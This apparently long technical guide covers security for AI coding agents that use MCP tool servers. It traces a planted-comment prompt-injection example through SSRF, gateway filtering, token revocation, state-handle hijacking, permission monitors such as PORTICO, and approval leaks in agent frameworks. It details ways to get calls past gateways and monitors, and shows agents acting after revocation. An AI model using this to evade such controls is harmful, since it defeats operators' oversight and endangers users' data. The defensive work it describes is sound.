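The schemas for tools' arguments can contain another kind of address. The July revision lets servers write them in the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, a standard for describing the structure of JSON data. In that vocabulary, `$ref` inserts a definition from elsewhere, either in the same document or at a web address:

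```json
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order": { "$ref": "https://schemas.example/order.json" }
  } }
```

If the client fetched such references automatically, a hostile server could make it send a request to an internal machine as soon as it listed the server's tools, before the model had called any. The Model Context Protocol announcement therefore forbids programs from fetching external references automatically. Programs should also limit how deeply schemas can nest and how long validation may take, since a complicated schema could otherwise tie up the client.

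### The October 2026 disclosures

SSRF is also common inside the tools. Many tools accept a URL or path from the agent and build a request from it. Anyone who can influence the agent can therefore influence where the server connects, and the server is often on an internal network that the agent can't reach.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports on five servers in which the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found this flaw:

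| Organization | What Mohiuddin found | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A crafted path could send requests from its database toolbox to internal or external addresses | Protection against DNS rebinding, and lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges |
| JPMorgan Chase | One of two fetching tools in a documentation server accepted any URL | Deployed, according to Mohiuddin |
| Weaviate, a database company | Settings for a Google module accepted other endpoints | Only Google API hosts remain allowed |
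| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | The server for the national open-data platform fetched URLs that outside parties supplied | Deployed, according to Mohiuddin |
| City government of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | Deployed, according to Mohiuddin |

The Google flaw is the best documented. It has a public advisory, the identifier CVE-2026-14540 and a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, and it affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of the toolbox. The program that sent the requests did not restrict redirects or check the target's IP address. Most of the other details come from Mohiuddin himself, who also says that five US federal government servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

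The flaw can easily enter a project that started without it, as happened at JPMorgan. The bank adapted its server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's URL. In JPMorgan's version, one tool checked domains against an allowlist, but the tool next to it didn't. Mohiuddin rated the finding as medium severity.

In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would each introduce it. The five cases fit that prediction. They don't show how common the flaw is, because he chose which servers to examine and the report doesn't include how many he found safe. But the cause he describes applies to any tool that fetches addresses. Such a tool needs a check that ordinary web programs also often lack, and MCP leaves that check to each tool's developer.

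Relying on a check in every tool is therefore a weak plan for operators. A proxy around the whole server can block internal addresses for all its tools, including any added later. A server that must reach some internal systems, such as a database toolbox, needs a short list of exceptions. Users of a remote server usually can't see whether its operator has set up such a proxy.

### Filtering calls by tool name

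Users can still use a gateway to limit which of a remote server's tools the agent may call. The client connects to the gateway, which decrypts each request, checks it and forwards it to the server over a second encrypted connection. An ordinary egress proxy can't enforce this limit because the tool's name is encrypted in transit.

Under the July revision, the gateway can base its decision on the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. For issue 412, its rules could be:

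| `Mcp-Method` | `Mcp-Name` | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `server/discover` or `tools/list` | Not needed | Forward |
| `tools/call` | `get_issue`, `read_file` or `create_pull_request` | Forward |
| `tools/call` | Anything else | Refuse |
| Anything else | Anything | Refuse |

If the operator adds the import tool described earlier, the gateway refuses calls to it until someone approves the tool. Until then, the agent can't use that tool to reach the attacker's site through the server. The gateway has to forward `create_pull_request` from the start, because the server's refusal of that call at 10:08 triggers the step-up.

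These rules work only if the server rejects any request whose headers and body disagree, as it is required to. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warned in *The New MCP Specification*, before the final release, that attackers could exploit such a mismatch. A planted comment can't normally cause one through the model, because the client writes the headers and the body from the same tool call. But a program that composes its own requests, such as a script with a stolen token, could label a forbidden call `get_issue` in its headers to get it past the gateway.

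A gateway can reasonably rely on the headers alone if the server is honest and follows the July revision. If nobody has tested the server's behavior, the gateway should compare the body with the headers itself, which adds some latency. Neither check can stop a malicious server, since it can do anything after receiving a permitted `get_issue` call.

Filtering by tool name is also coarse, since the rules above would let the agent open a pull request in any repository that its token covers. The revision lets the server's developer mark an argument in the tool's schema with `x-mcp-header`, and the client then sends its value as a header too. If `repository` were marked, the gateway could refuse every call for a repository other than `shop/checkout`. As Zavodchik and colleagues point out, every proxy and logging system that handles the decrypted request can read such a header, so developers shouldn't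 mark arguments that contain passwords or personal data.

The contents of the pull request are too long for a header, so a gateway has to read the body to search them for customer records. Header rules also don't apply to `run_query`, which the client sends over stdio. The host can check that call before sending it, and the broker can check the resulting query.

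## Withdrawing credentials when the run ends

When the agent stops at 10:12, the egress proxy can close its rules to cut off traffic from the developer's machine, but two access tokens for the code-hosting server remain valid. Anyone who has copied one from a log can use it from another network until it expires or someone revokes it (makes it invalid early).

### What MCP requires

MCP has no rule for the end of a run. The closest guidance is in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), which says that authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens and must rotate the refresh tokens of public clients (programs, such as the editor, that can't store a secret securely). The page doesn't define "short-lived", and neither provision obliges the client to do anything when it has finished.

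The Model Context Protocol specification's list of the standards it builds on omits RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, and RFC 7662, the OAuth standard for checking whether a token is still valid. An authorization server can offer both and a client can use them, but a client that follows only the MCP specification can stop sending requests when the run ends without revoking its token. The working draft of the next revision has no revocation call either.

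The July revision also removed the only signal that a client had finished. Under the November 2025 revision, clients were supposed to send a DELETE request to end a session they no longer needed. The request left the token valid, but it notified the server that the client was done. Without sessions, the code-hosting server can't distinguish the end of a run from a pause between calls.

### How long access lasts after 10:12

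The time a token remains usable after a run is

remaining time = max(0, time of issue + lifetime − end of run)

Suppose both tokens last 60 minutes and the run ends at 10:12. The client got the first token at 10:00, and the step-up didn't cancel it, so it stays valid for another 48 minutes. The client got the second token, with `pulls:write`, at 10:08, so it stays valid for another 56 minutes. The agent had the write permission for four minutes, but a thief with the second token could use it for the remaining 56.

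If tokens last 5 minutes, the first expires at 10:05, while the agent is still reading code. The client replaces it with one that lasts until 10:10. The write token issued at 10:08 expires at 10:13, one minute after the run ends.

When the access token expires at 10:05, the server must answer it with a 401, and a client without a refresh token has to send the developer back to the browser for a replacement. Few developers would accept that every five minutes, so short-lived access tokens usually come with a refresh token. If the refresh token still works after the run ends, the 5-minute limit no longer limits how long access lasts. A refresh token that lasts 30 days can obtain 8,640 consecutive 5-minute tokens, each of which can include the write permission from 10:08.

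| Setup | First token after 10:12 | Write token after 10:12 |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, no refresh token | 48 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 5-minute tokens, refresh token revoked at 10:12 | Already expired | At most 1 minute |
| 5-minute tokens, 30-day refresh token left in place | Renewable for up to 30 days | Renewable for up to 30 days |

The last row can be worse in practice, because some authorization servers restart the 30 days with every renewal.

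### Refresh tokens and `offline_access`

In plain OAuth, a client has no standard way to ask for a refresh token. The authorization server decides, based on its own policy and on whether the client's metadata lists `refresh_token` among its grant types. The Example Editor file shown earlier lists only `authorization_code`, so its maker would have to add `refresh_token`.

Some authorization servers issue refresh tokens only to clients that request the OpenID Connect scope `offline_access`. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, reported that major clients such as Cursor, Claude and Visual Studio Code weren't requesting it, because they didn't know whether a given server supported or expected it. Without it, users could have to sign in often. Under the July revision, a client may add `offline_access` when the authorization server's metadata lists it, though the server can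 still decline.

Tool servers should leave `offline_access` out of their 401 replies and their lists of scopes, because no tool needs a refresh token to work. If the scope is listed, a client that falls back on requesting every listed scope will ask for long-lived access without anyone deciding that it should.

A host needs a refresh token for a run of several hours with 5-minute tokens, but shouldn't request one for a twelve-minute run with 60-minute tokens. A host that handles both kinds of run should decide whether to request one before the first consent page, since the step-up rule would otherwise repeat `offline_access` in every later request. The authorization server can't rely on clients to request refresh tokens only when they need them. Dawson points out that clients write their own metadata, so a malicious one can claim support for refresh tokens to get them.

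Rotation limits the damage from a stolen refresh token. Each time the client uses its refresh token, the authorization server returns a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief uses a copied token before the client does, the client will present a canceled token at its next refresh. Either one could be the thief, so the server revokes the current token as well and both lose access.

This alarm depends on the client refreshing again, which after 10:12 may not happen until the developer's next run, possibly days later. A thief who first uses the copy at 10:20 can keep renewing it until then without triggering the alarm. Rotation therefore protects an active connection much better than an abandoned one, so the host should revoke the refresh token rather than rely on rotation.

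### Revocation and introspection

An authorization server that supports RFC 7009 lists a `revocation_endpoint` in its metadata. The client sends the token there, shown here without the usual encoding of special characters:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.code.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=<refresh token>
&token_type_hint=refresh_token
&client_id=https://editor.example/oauth/client.json
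```

The server replies with status 200 whether it has revoked the token or doesn't recognize it, so a host that sends a garbled copy gets the same reply as one that sends the right token. Servers that implement the standard must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same authorization.

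A tool server may not be notified when a token is revoked. Many tool servers validate signed tokens themselves, and revocation doesn't change the token they check. A write token that the authorization server revoked at 10:12 still has a valid signature and an `exp` of 11:08, so the code-hosting server accepts it for another 56 minutes. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the OAuth standard itself allows for this delay, since notice of a revocation can reach some servers later than others.

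With token introspection, defined in RFC 7662, the tool server sends the token to the authorization server and asks whether it is active. For a revoked token the reply is `{"active": false}`. The tool server can ask on every call or reuse an answer for a short time:

| | Server validates the token itself | Introspection on every call | Introspection, answers kept for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
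| Token revoked at 10:12 stops working | At 11:08 | At the next call | By 10:13 |
| Extra requests | None | One per call | At most one per minute for each token |
| Authorization server is down | Calls continue | Calls fail | Calls fail once the stored answer is too old |

A server can also combine the methods. The code-hosting server could validate tokens itself for `get_issue` and use introspection for `create_pull_request`, where wrongly accepting a call does more harm. Alternatively, the authorization server can send tool servers the `jti` values of revoked tokens, which they keep on a list until those tokens expire. This avoids a request on each call, but a tool server will accept a revoked token until it receives that token's `jti`.

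MCP doesn't require a tool server to tell clients which method it uses. A developer who wants to know has to ask the operator or try a revoked token.

### State handles

Revoking tokens doesn't delete data a server has stored for the run. For example, if the code for a pull request is too large for one call, the first call to `create_pull_request` returns a state handle, `draft-9c41e7`, which the model passes back with each further part.

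MCP has no rules for when a state handle stops being valid. It treats the handle as an ordinary argument, and its page on tools, quoted in TinyFish's *somebody has to hold the basket*, states that MCP "has no concept of a state handle". Each server's developer has to decide who may use a handle and for how long.

State handle hijacking exploits servers where nobody has made that decision properly:

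1. The server creates `draft-9c41e7` for the developer and returns it in a tool result.
2. An attacker with an account on the same server finds the handle in a shared transcript, or guesses it because the server numbers its drafts in order.
3. The attacker calls `create_pull_request` with their own valid token and the developer's handle.
4. The server checks the token but not who owns the draft, and adds the attacker's code to it.

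The audience and scope checks don't help, because the attacker's token is genuine. The Model Context Protocol security guide forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends using random handles that expire and storing the data under a key that combines the handle with the user's identity, such as `u-20817:draft-9c41e7`. The server must take the identity from the verified token, never from the request's arguments. When the attacker presents another user's handle, the server looks under the attacker's own identity and finds nothing.

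Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, argues that handles are easier to steal than the old session identifiers, which stayed in an HTTP header that the model never saw. A handle is part of the conversation and can end up in a ticket or a chat message. Pik works for Backslash, which sells software for monitoring developers' machines. Pik's claim that anyone who has a handle gains access is too strong, since it applies only to servers that skip the ownership check, but handles can still leak. Pik also describes the reverse attack, in which a malicious tool result gives the model the attacker's handle, so the agent works on the attacker's data. The ownership check stops this too, because the developer's token doesn't match the attacker's handle.

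Checking the user's identity doesn't separate two runs by the same developer. At 10:30 the agent has a new task but the same user identity, so a planted comment containing the handle `draft-9c41e7` could get it to change the earlier draft. To prevent this, the server has to expire the handle when the first run ends or give it a short lifetime from the start.

### A closing procedure

The host, rather than the model, should carry out the closing steps, because a planted instruction could persuade the model to skip them. For issue 412 the order would be:

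1. **Stop new calls.** The host stops passing the model's tool calls to the MCP clients. If a client kept going, it would respond to the 401 that follows revocation by starting the authorization flow again, and could end up with a fresh token.
2. **Revoke the refresh token.** As long as it works, its holder can replace any access token that the host revokes.
3. **Revoke both access tokens.** The authorization server may already have invalidated them in step 2, but the token from 10:00 and the one from 10:08 can come from separate authorizations, so the host should send each one.
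4. **Remove the developer's grant if it served only this run.** The grant is the authorization server's record that the developer approved this client. If it stays, the server may issue the next token without showing a consent page. If other runs use the same client, removing the grant can disconnect them too.
5. **Expire the state handles.** Ideally the server does this itself. If it only offers a tool for discarding a draft, the host has to call that tool before step 3, while it still has a valid token.
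6. **Close the network path.** The proxy removes the run's rules and drops its open connections. This comes after the revocation requests because they have to reach `auth.code.example`.
7. **Verify refusal.** The host sends a harmless request, such as `get_issue`, with each revoked access token and expects a 401. A 403 isn't good enough, because it can mean that the server still considers the token valid and only found a scope missing.

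The test in step 7 needs its own network path. If it goes through the rules that the proxy has just closed, the proxy will block it, and the result won't show whether the token still works. Running the test from a small checking service on another machine avoids this. If the code-hosting server validates tokens itself, the test will fail at 10:13 even if the host has followed every step correctly. The host should then record when the tokens expire and treat the run as open until 11:08.

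If a server's operator offers revocation only through a web console, someone has to do steps 2 and 3 by hand after each run and is likely to forget. Short-lived tokens without a refresh token are safer for such a server.

The local database server needs a separate closing step. In the broker design, the grant for `orders` and `payments` lasts until 10:30, so the host should tell the broker to end it at 10:12. The host should also stop the server process if no other run is using it. Without a broker, the server's password stays valid until an administrator changes it.

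### Closing a permission during the run

An agent stops needing some permissions before its run ends. If the agent kept updating the documentation until 10:40, it would have write permission for half an hour after opening the only pull request it needed. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor between a coding agent's model and its tools that withdraws such permissions as soon as they are no longer needed.

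PORTICO works from a contract written before the task starts. The contract lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each temporary permission, and what is always forbidden. In the paper's main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from `src/api.py` on to `src/serialization.py`:

1. At the start, the model can use only the first file, its test file and the test command.
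2. The model asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract lists this file as a permitted extension, so PORTICO issues a grant. The request doesn't open the file. It produces temporary handles for reading and writing, which the model can use from its next step.
3. The model reads and edits the file through these handles. Unlike the state handles above, they stand for permissions and not for stored data.
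4. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the list of actions the model sees.
5. The model tries an old handle. PORTICO refuses before the tool runs, because each handle is valid only for the grant period in which it was issued.

If the model requests `notes/packaging.md` at any point, PORTICO denies the request because the contract forbids it. The model can't close or extend a grant by writing that it has finished a step or that someone has approved. PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as the result of a test that the monitor itself launched, a signal from the program that manages the task, or a decision by an authenticated person.

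To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same moments, but never closed them:

| Attempt after the grant should have ended | PORTICO allowed | Version without closure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Write through an old handle, fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
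| Change files or git data, or contact a host, scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same kinds of action, live model with planted instructions | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the first test, both versions completed all ten tasks and stayed within the contract, so closing grants caused no failures there. The perfect split is unsurprising because a system that never closes grants accepts old handles by design. Santos-Grueiro describes the fixed-script test as a check that the protocol works as specified. None of these tests measures how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work.

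A third system in the fixed-script test showed the model a broad range of actions and checked handles only when the model tried to use them. It also refused all six writes, so the check just before execution is enough to stop them. Hiding expired permissions from the model has a smaller and less certain benefit. In 20 runs, the model made 67 forbidden attempts with PORTICO and 84 with the broader view and the same checks. In a separate set of tasks, it made more forbidden attempts with PORTICO (48) than with the broader view (39).

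PORTICO also blocks some legitimate work. In 185 runs of controlled coding tasks, the agent finished 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. In supplementary tests on real Python projects, the agent succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup with PORTICO, and in all 42 with the version that never closed grants. The failures came from contracts that closed a grant too early or offered no way to reopen it, and from models that didn't request access again.

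The guarantees depend on every tool call going through the monitor, and on the monitor's catalog correctly identifying which resource each call touches and what the call does to it. That is hard for shell commands, so PORTICO blocks those it can't classify unless someone approves them. If calls can run at the same time, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before each takes effect, or a call approved just before closure will still go through. The contract must also be correct, because PORTICO will enforce any mistaken permissions in it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write, which could determine whether the system is worthwhile for twelve-minute runs.

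PORTICO is available as an MCP server, so a developer can try it with an existing coding agent. It doesn't replace revocation, though. Closing a grant at 10:09 stops the agent from opening a second pull request, but the token is still valid at the code host, and a thief with a copy can use it there without going through the monitor.

### Revocation across several gateways

A company with many tool servers may run several gateways, each of which remembers for a while that a run has access. The revocation then has to reach all of them. Liu and colleagues divide its progress into six stages:

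| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the credential and has confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden change has occurred during a fixed observation period |

An administrator's screen could show success at any of the first four stages while a gateway still accepts calls. To test this, the researchers set up 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways and two receivers that each forwarded notices from Keycloak, an open-source identity server, to four of the gateways. They then used a firewall rule to cut the second receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so Keycloak received no indication of a problem.

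After each revocation, a test program sent 225 tool calls that would each create a file or a database row. The four gateways behind the first receiver refused all 113 of their calls. The other four allowed all 112 of theirs, and all of them took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers left the connection intact or restored it, the gateways refused every call.

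The researchers cut off half the gateways, which happened to handle 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%). The experiment shows what follows from such a fault, but that proportion doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

The paper also tests a live agent based on GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks, revoking its access after the first tool call. In 20 runs where the revocation notice reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. In 20 runs where the notice didn't reach them, it made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. The agent completed its task in only 4 of the 60 formal runs, which included 20 without revocation, so these counts come largely from an agent that was struggling. Still, they show that an agent can keep working for many steps after its access is revoked if no gateway refuses its calls.

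Keycloak can also let receivers fetch notices themselves, but this second route doesn't necessarily fix the gap, because once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, Keycloak won't deliver it that way again. The system would have to keep each notice pending until every gateway has confirmed it, or resend it when confirmations are missing. Even if no notice arrives, a gateway that checks the token's expiry time will refuse the token once it expires.

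This affects the last step of the closing procedure for issue 412. Under the July revision, any copy of a server can answer any request, so one refused call may only mean that the request reached a gateway that had received the notice. The checking service should test every gateway separately.

Proposed standards cover parts of the problem. Global Token Revocation, an Internet-Draft, would let a system such as a company's identity provider tell an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. This suits a departing employee or a stolen laptop better than the end of one run, because it would also cut off the developer's other agents. According to Liu and colleagues, the draft distinguishes accepting a revocation request from completing it, and allows an optional notice of completion. But completion covers only the issuer's own tokens and doesn't require confirmation from gateways.

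The Agent Authorization Profile is an Internet-Draft by Angel Cruz aimed at agents. Liu and colleagues group it with proposals for delivering revocation notices and for invalidating permissions that depend on a revoked one. They cite version 01, dated 7 February 2026, as work in progress. Internet-Drafts are not standards and expire after about six months unless renewed, so that version would have lapsed in August.

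## Work that continues after access is revoked

Work the agent set off earlier may still be running even if every gateway refuses the agent's calls after 10:12. In the example, the code host notified the company's build service about the new pull request, and the build service started a build at 10:11. The build runs tests for twenty minutes, then puts a preview copy of the shop online at 10:31. It uses the build service's own key, so it continues after the host revokes the agent's tokens. If a planted comment got the agent to put customer records in the pull request, the preview could publish them 19 minutes after the run ended.

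### How an action outlives its credential

Many services check a credential only when they accept a request. They do the rest of the work later, often under their own account.

| Form | In the example | Effect of revoking the agent's tokens | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued job | The build waits for a free machine | None | Cancel it at the build service |
| Webhook (an automatic message to another system) | The code host notifies the build service of every change to the pull request | None | Close the pull request or remove the webhook |
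| Scheduled task | The fix, once merged, adds a nightly test | None | Delete the schedule |
| Derived credential | The code host gives the build a key for downloading the code | Depends on whether the code host links the key to the token | Revoke the key or let it expire |
| Sub-agent | The agent starts a second agent, with its own token, to review the fix | None, unless both tokens come from the same grant | Revoke the second token |
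| Accepted operation | The hosting service has accepted the preview but not yet put it online | None, if the service doesn't check again | Cancel it in time, or remove the preview afterwards |

Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can have independent credentials, so their authority may come to differ from what the user delegated. The last row is easy to overlook because the token was valid when the service checked it. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a token may be used to authorize preparing an operation but not be checked again at the final step.

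### Long-running calls and `tasks/cancel`

Some tool calls, such as database migrations, take too long for the client to wait for an ordinary reply. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) introduced an experimental way to fetch their results later. The July 2026 revision moved this feature out of the core protocol into an optional extension. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, the extension can develop on a separate schedule from the core protocol.

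Suppose the code-hosting server treats `create_pull_request` as a task that ends when the build does. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, the call would go like this:

1. The client declares in its request that it supports the extension.
2. The server decides to run this call as a task. It stores the task and replies with `resultType` set to `task`, an identifier called `taskId`, a status and a suggested interval for checking back.
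3. The client checks the status with `tasks/get`. If the server needs an answer from the developer, the client sends it with `tasks/update`.
4. At 10:12 the host wants the build to stop, so the client sends `tasks/cancel`.
5. The server acknowledges the request with an empty result.

A server's acknowledgment of a cancellation request doesn't show that a build has stopped. Model Context Protocol guidance describes cancellation as cooperative, so the server should honor the request when it can, but the task may still finish normally. Servers often can't guarantee more than this, since a code host can't recall a preview that another company's hosting service has already put online. The client has to keep calling `tasks/get` until the task reaches a final status. Even a "cancelled" status applies only to the server's task, and the build may continue if it is a separate job on another system.

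As an extra step in the closing procedure, the host has to send `tasks/cancel` before revoking the tokens. It then has no token left to check whether the cancellation worked, but a small monitoring service with its own read-only access to the build service can check instead.

The host also has to save the `taskId`, because a host that loses it in a crash has no standard way to find the task again. The earlier version had a `tasks/list` request, but the new one drops it because, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, a server can't safely limit the list to the right caller without sessions.

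### Stop controls in agent frameworks

The host's own software can also let actions through after a stop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval prompts, cancellation and timeouts in six open-source frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs didn't use a language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks.

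| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling leak | An action takes effect while another branch of the same step waits for approval | All five frameworks that offer approval before an action (CrewAI offers only review afterwards) |
| Double execution | The framework restarts a step after approval and repeats an action from before the pause | LangGraph and LangGraph.js |
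| Late effect after cancellation | The caller learns that the run is cancelled, and then a tool finishes its action | All six |
| Late effect after a timeout | The framework or host reports a timeout, and then a tool finishes its action | LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework |

In the Python frameworks, actions that took effect after cancellation came from tools running on a separate thread, which cancellation doesn't interrupt. When a call timed out, CrewAI instead kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had taken effect, and only then reported the timeout.

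The sibling leak is the most serious failure because it makes the developer's refusal useless. In one demonstration, a real HTTP request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows and found that all 577 actions in the same step as an approval took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 actions placed after the approval did. LangGraph developers can therefore avoid the leak by placing every consequential action after the approval, not in the same step.

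To see whether live models trigger the leak, Khan ran four of them on three tasks:

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The rate of 215 in 1,200 runs (18%) is not an estimate for everyday use, because Khan chose three tasks that tended to produce the leak and the test workflow placed the consequential action beside the approval. Every time a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless one, the consequential action leaked. On tasks from τ-bench, an independent benchmark, this combination didn't occur in any of the 71 sets of calls that included an action needing approval. GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions at once on τ-bench tasks. When Khan gave it tasks that called for two such actions, it requested both together in all 500 runs.

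Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, though none describes an action taking effect while a user was still deciding. Evidence from real use is stronger for double execution and failed cancellation.

Temporal, a workflow system that records completed steps so that it can resume after a crash, solved only part of the problem in Khan's tests. It didn't repeat actions, but an action could still take effect during an approval pause, and a tool that didn't regularly report back to Temporal finished after cancellation.

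The proposed fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before it happens. It holds actions that need approval, and refuses rejected actions, repeats of released ones and anything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the check took about a millisecond per write. SoundGate checks only the actions sent through it, so if a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool's actions happen unchecked unless the operating system blocks its other routes out.

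For issue 412, such a gate would block a late `create_pull_request` call from a leftover thread. It wouldn't stop the build, because the code host triggered that from its own servers.

### Retiring one authority everywhere

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 paper deals with work that has already spread to other systems. The goal is what they call root-scoped quiescence, a state in which one source of authority can no longer cause any new effect in any of the systems covered. In the example, the source is the developer's approval for this run. The protocol has four parts:

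1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger records at 10:12 that the approval has ended. From then on, nobody can use it to issue or extend a permission. The ledger also fixes the list of systems to check and the messages already on their way between them.
2. **Place a barrier at every system that can commit an effect.** The code host, build service and hosting service each start refusing operations that depend on the retired approval. An operation may still get through between 10:12 and the moment a system's barrier goes up. The system must then provide a receipt showing that it accepted the operation before the barrier.
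3. **Account for messages in transit.** The code host may report that it has nothing left to send, and the build service that it has received nothing, while a message is traveling between them. Each message therefore has its own identifier, and the protocol needs proof that the recipient accepted or refused it, or that it expired.
4. **Give one of three answers.** "Stopped" requires complete evidence from every system. "Not stopped" means that the evidence shows unfinished work. "Cannot tell" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, and no amount of waiting turns this into "stopped" by itself.

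If the hosting service put its barrier up at 10:13, it would refuse the preview at 10:31, but only if the build carried a record that it depends on the developer's approval. An ordinary build service deploys under its own account, so the hosting service can't connect the preview to the agent's run.

When work is "stopped" in this narrow sense, other work may continue on the same systems, and the barriers don't undo earlier effects. If the preview is already public, someone has to take it down separately.

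### A worker shared by two authorities

The main counterexample in Zhu and Wang involves a remote worker that serves two authorities, A and B. Suppose A is the developer's run and B is a standing order from the release team. Work under A has placed a message in the worker's queue and reserved space for a preview. The host then receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the token and detects that its own process has exited. The worker can still take the message from the queue and publish the preview, even though all three signs suggest that the work has stopped.

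Shutting down the worker would prevent this but also interrupt the release team's work. If the worker keeps running, it may finish A's job because B also trusts it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose access when someone withdraws a delegation. They draw delegations as arrows in a graph *G*. An agent is authorized if at least one path of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, and reach(*G*) is the set of all such agents. If someone withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that lose access are

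*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

The backslash means "except those also in". Suppose A and B both delegate to the worker C, which delegates to a deployment agent D:

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|
| A to C | None |
| B to C | None |
| Both | C and D |

A system that revokes everything below a withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop C and D in the first case. The last row shows why simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. A program that handled each one separately against the original graph and combined the results would revoke nothing. On random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 tested sets of withdrawals. A revocation limited to one company's records can also miss D if A is C's only source of authority and D belongs to another company.

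VERA lets an agent keep working after a delegation is withdrawn if the agent still has authority from another source. In a test that replayed 500 runs of LangGraph workflows, 320 withdrawals involved a shared agent with a second source of authority. VERA preserved the agent every time, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it every time. VERA's rule requires this result, so the test mainly confirms that the program follows the rule. The runs also repeated only 25 combinations of workflow and input. Because VERA treats any one authority as sufficient, it doesn't fit a company that requires two approvals. It also leaves the delivery of revocation notices to other systems.

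VERA would correctly let the shared worker continue under B, but it doesn't deal with the message that A's work left in the queue. Zhu and Wang's protocol allows that job to continue only if B's authority independently covers exactly the same operation. The system must then switch the job from A to B in a single step and record the change. If the release team's standing order covers only reviewed code, the preview for issue 412 doesn't qualify, and the worker must drop it. If the job needed both authorities from the start, withdrawing A also ends it.

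### Tests without real services

Zhu and Wang wrote down the expected outcomes of 17 test cases in advance, and their program matched all 17. Seven of the cases tested an effect that a worker process had already scheduled, or an attempt to use the retired authority after a restart or from an outdated process:

| Measures in place | Cases | What happened to the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
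| Authority retired, but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Authority retired, with a barrier | 2 | Refused |
| The same, after a restart or from an outdated process | 2 | Refused |

The first three rows used the same order of events, so the barrier caused the difference in their results. The other ten cases covered situations such as missing evidence, messages in transit and switching a job to another authority.

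A second program checked the records of all 17 cases and reached the same results as the first. The researchers then made 44 altered records, for example by reordering events so that a message was sent after the authority had ended, and recalculated the checksums so that the files looked intact. The second program rejected all 44, which shows that it checks the order and meaning of events as well as the checksums.

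None of these tests contacted a real service; the effects were entries in a local log, and names such as "MCP task" were only labels. The tests show that the rules can work as a program and that the barrier stops late effects in these situations, but they can't show whether a commercial build service could install such a barrier or list all its unfinished jobs. The paper's general guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes, among other things, that the list of systems is complete and that every effect must pass a barrier.

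The proof also covers systems that provide too little information. If a build service offers no job list, barrier, enforced expiry or final receipt, an outside observer would get the same replies whether or not a delayed job remained. No monitoring program can distinguish the two cases, so the correct answer is "cannot tell".

### What a team can get from services it doesn't control

A typical team closing the run for issue 412 might get these answers at 10:13:

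| System | Available evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own broker and database | A closed grant and a list of open queries | Stopped, if no query is open |
| Build service | Status of the build | Not stopped |
| Hosting service | A list of previews, but not of requests still being processed | Cannot tell |
| Other systems that receive the code host's webhooks | None | Cannot tell |

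In systems it runs itself, the team can stop jobs left over from closed runs. Each job carries the identifier of the run that caused it, and the worker checks that identifier against a table of closed runs immediately before the step that takes effect. The check and that step have to happen as one operation, or the run could close between them.

For outside services, the team often has to rely on expiry. If the service enforces time limits, the team can calculate when the last build must have ended:

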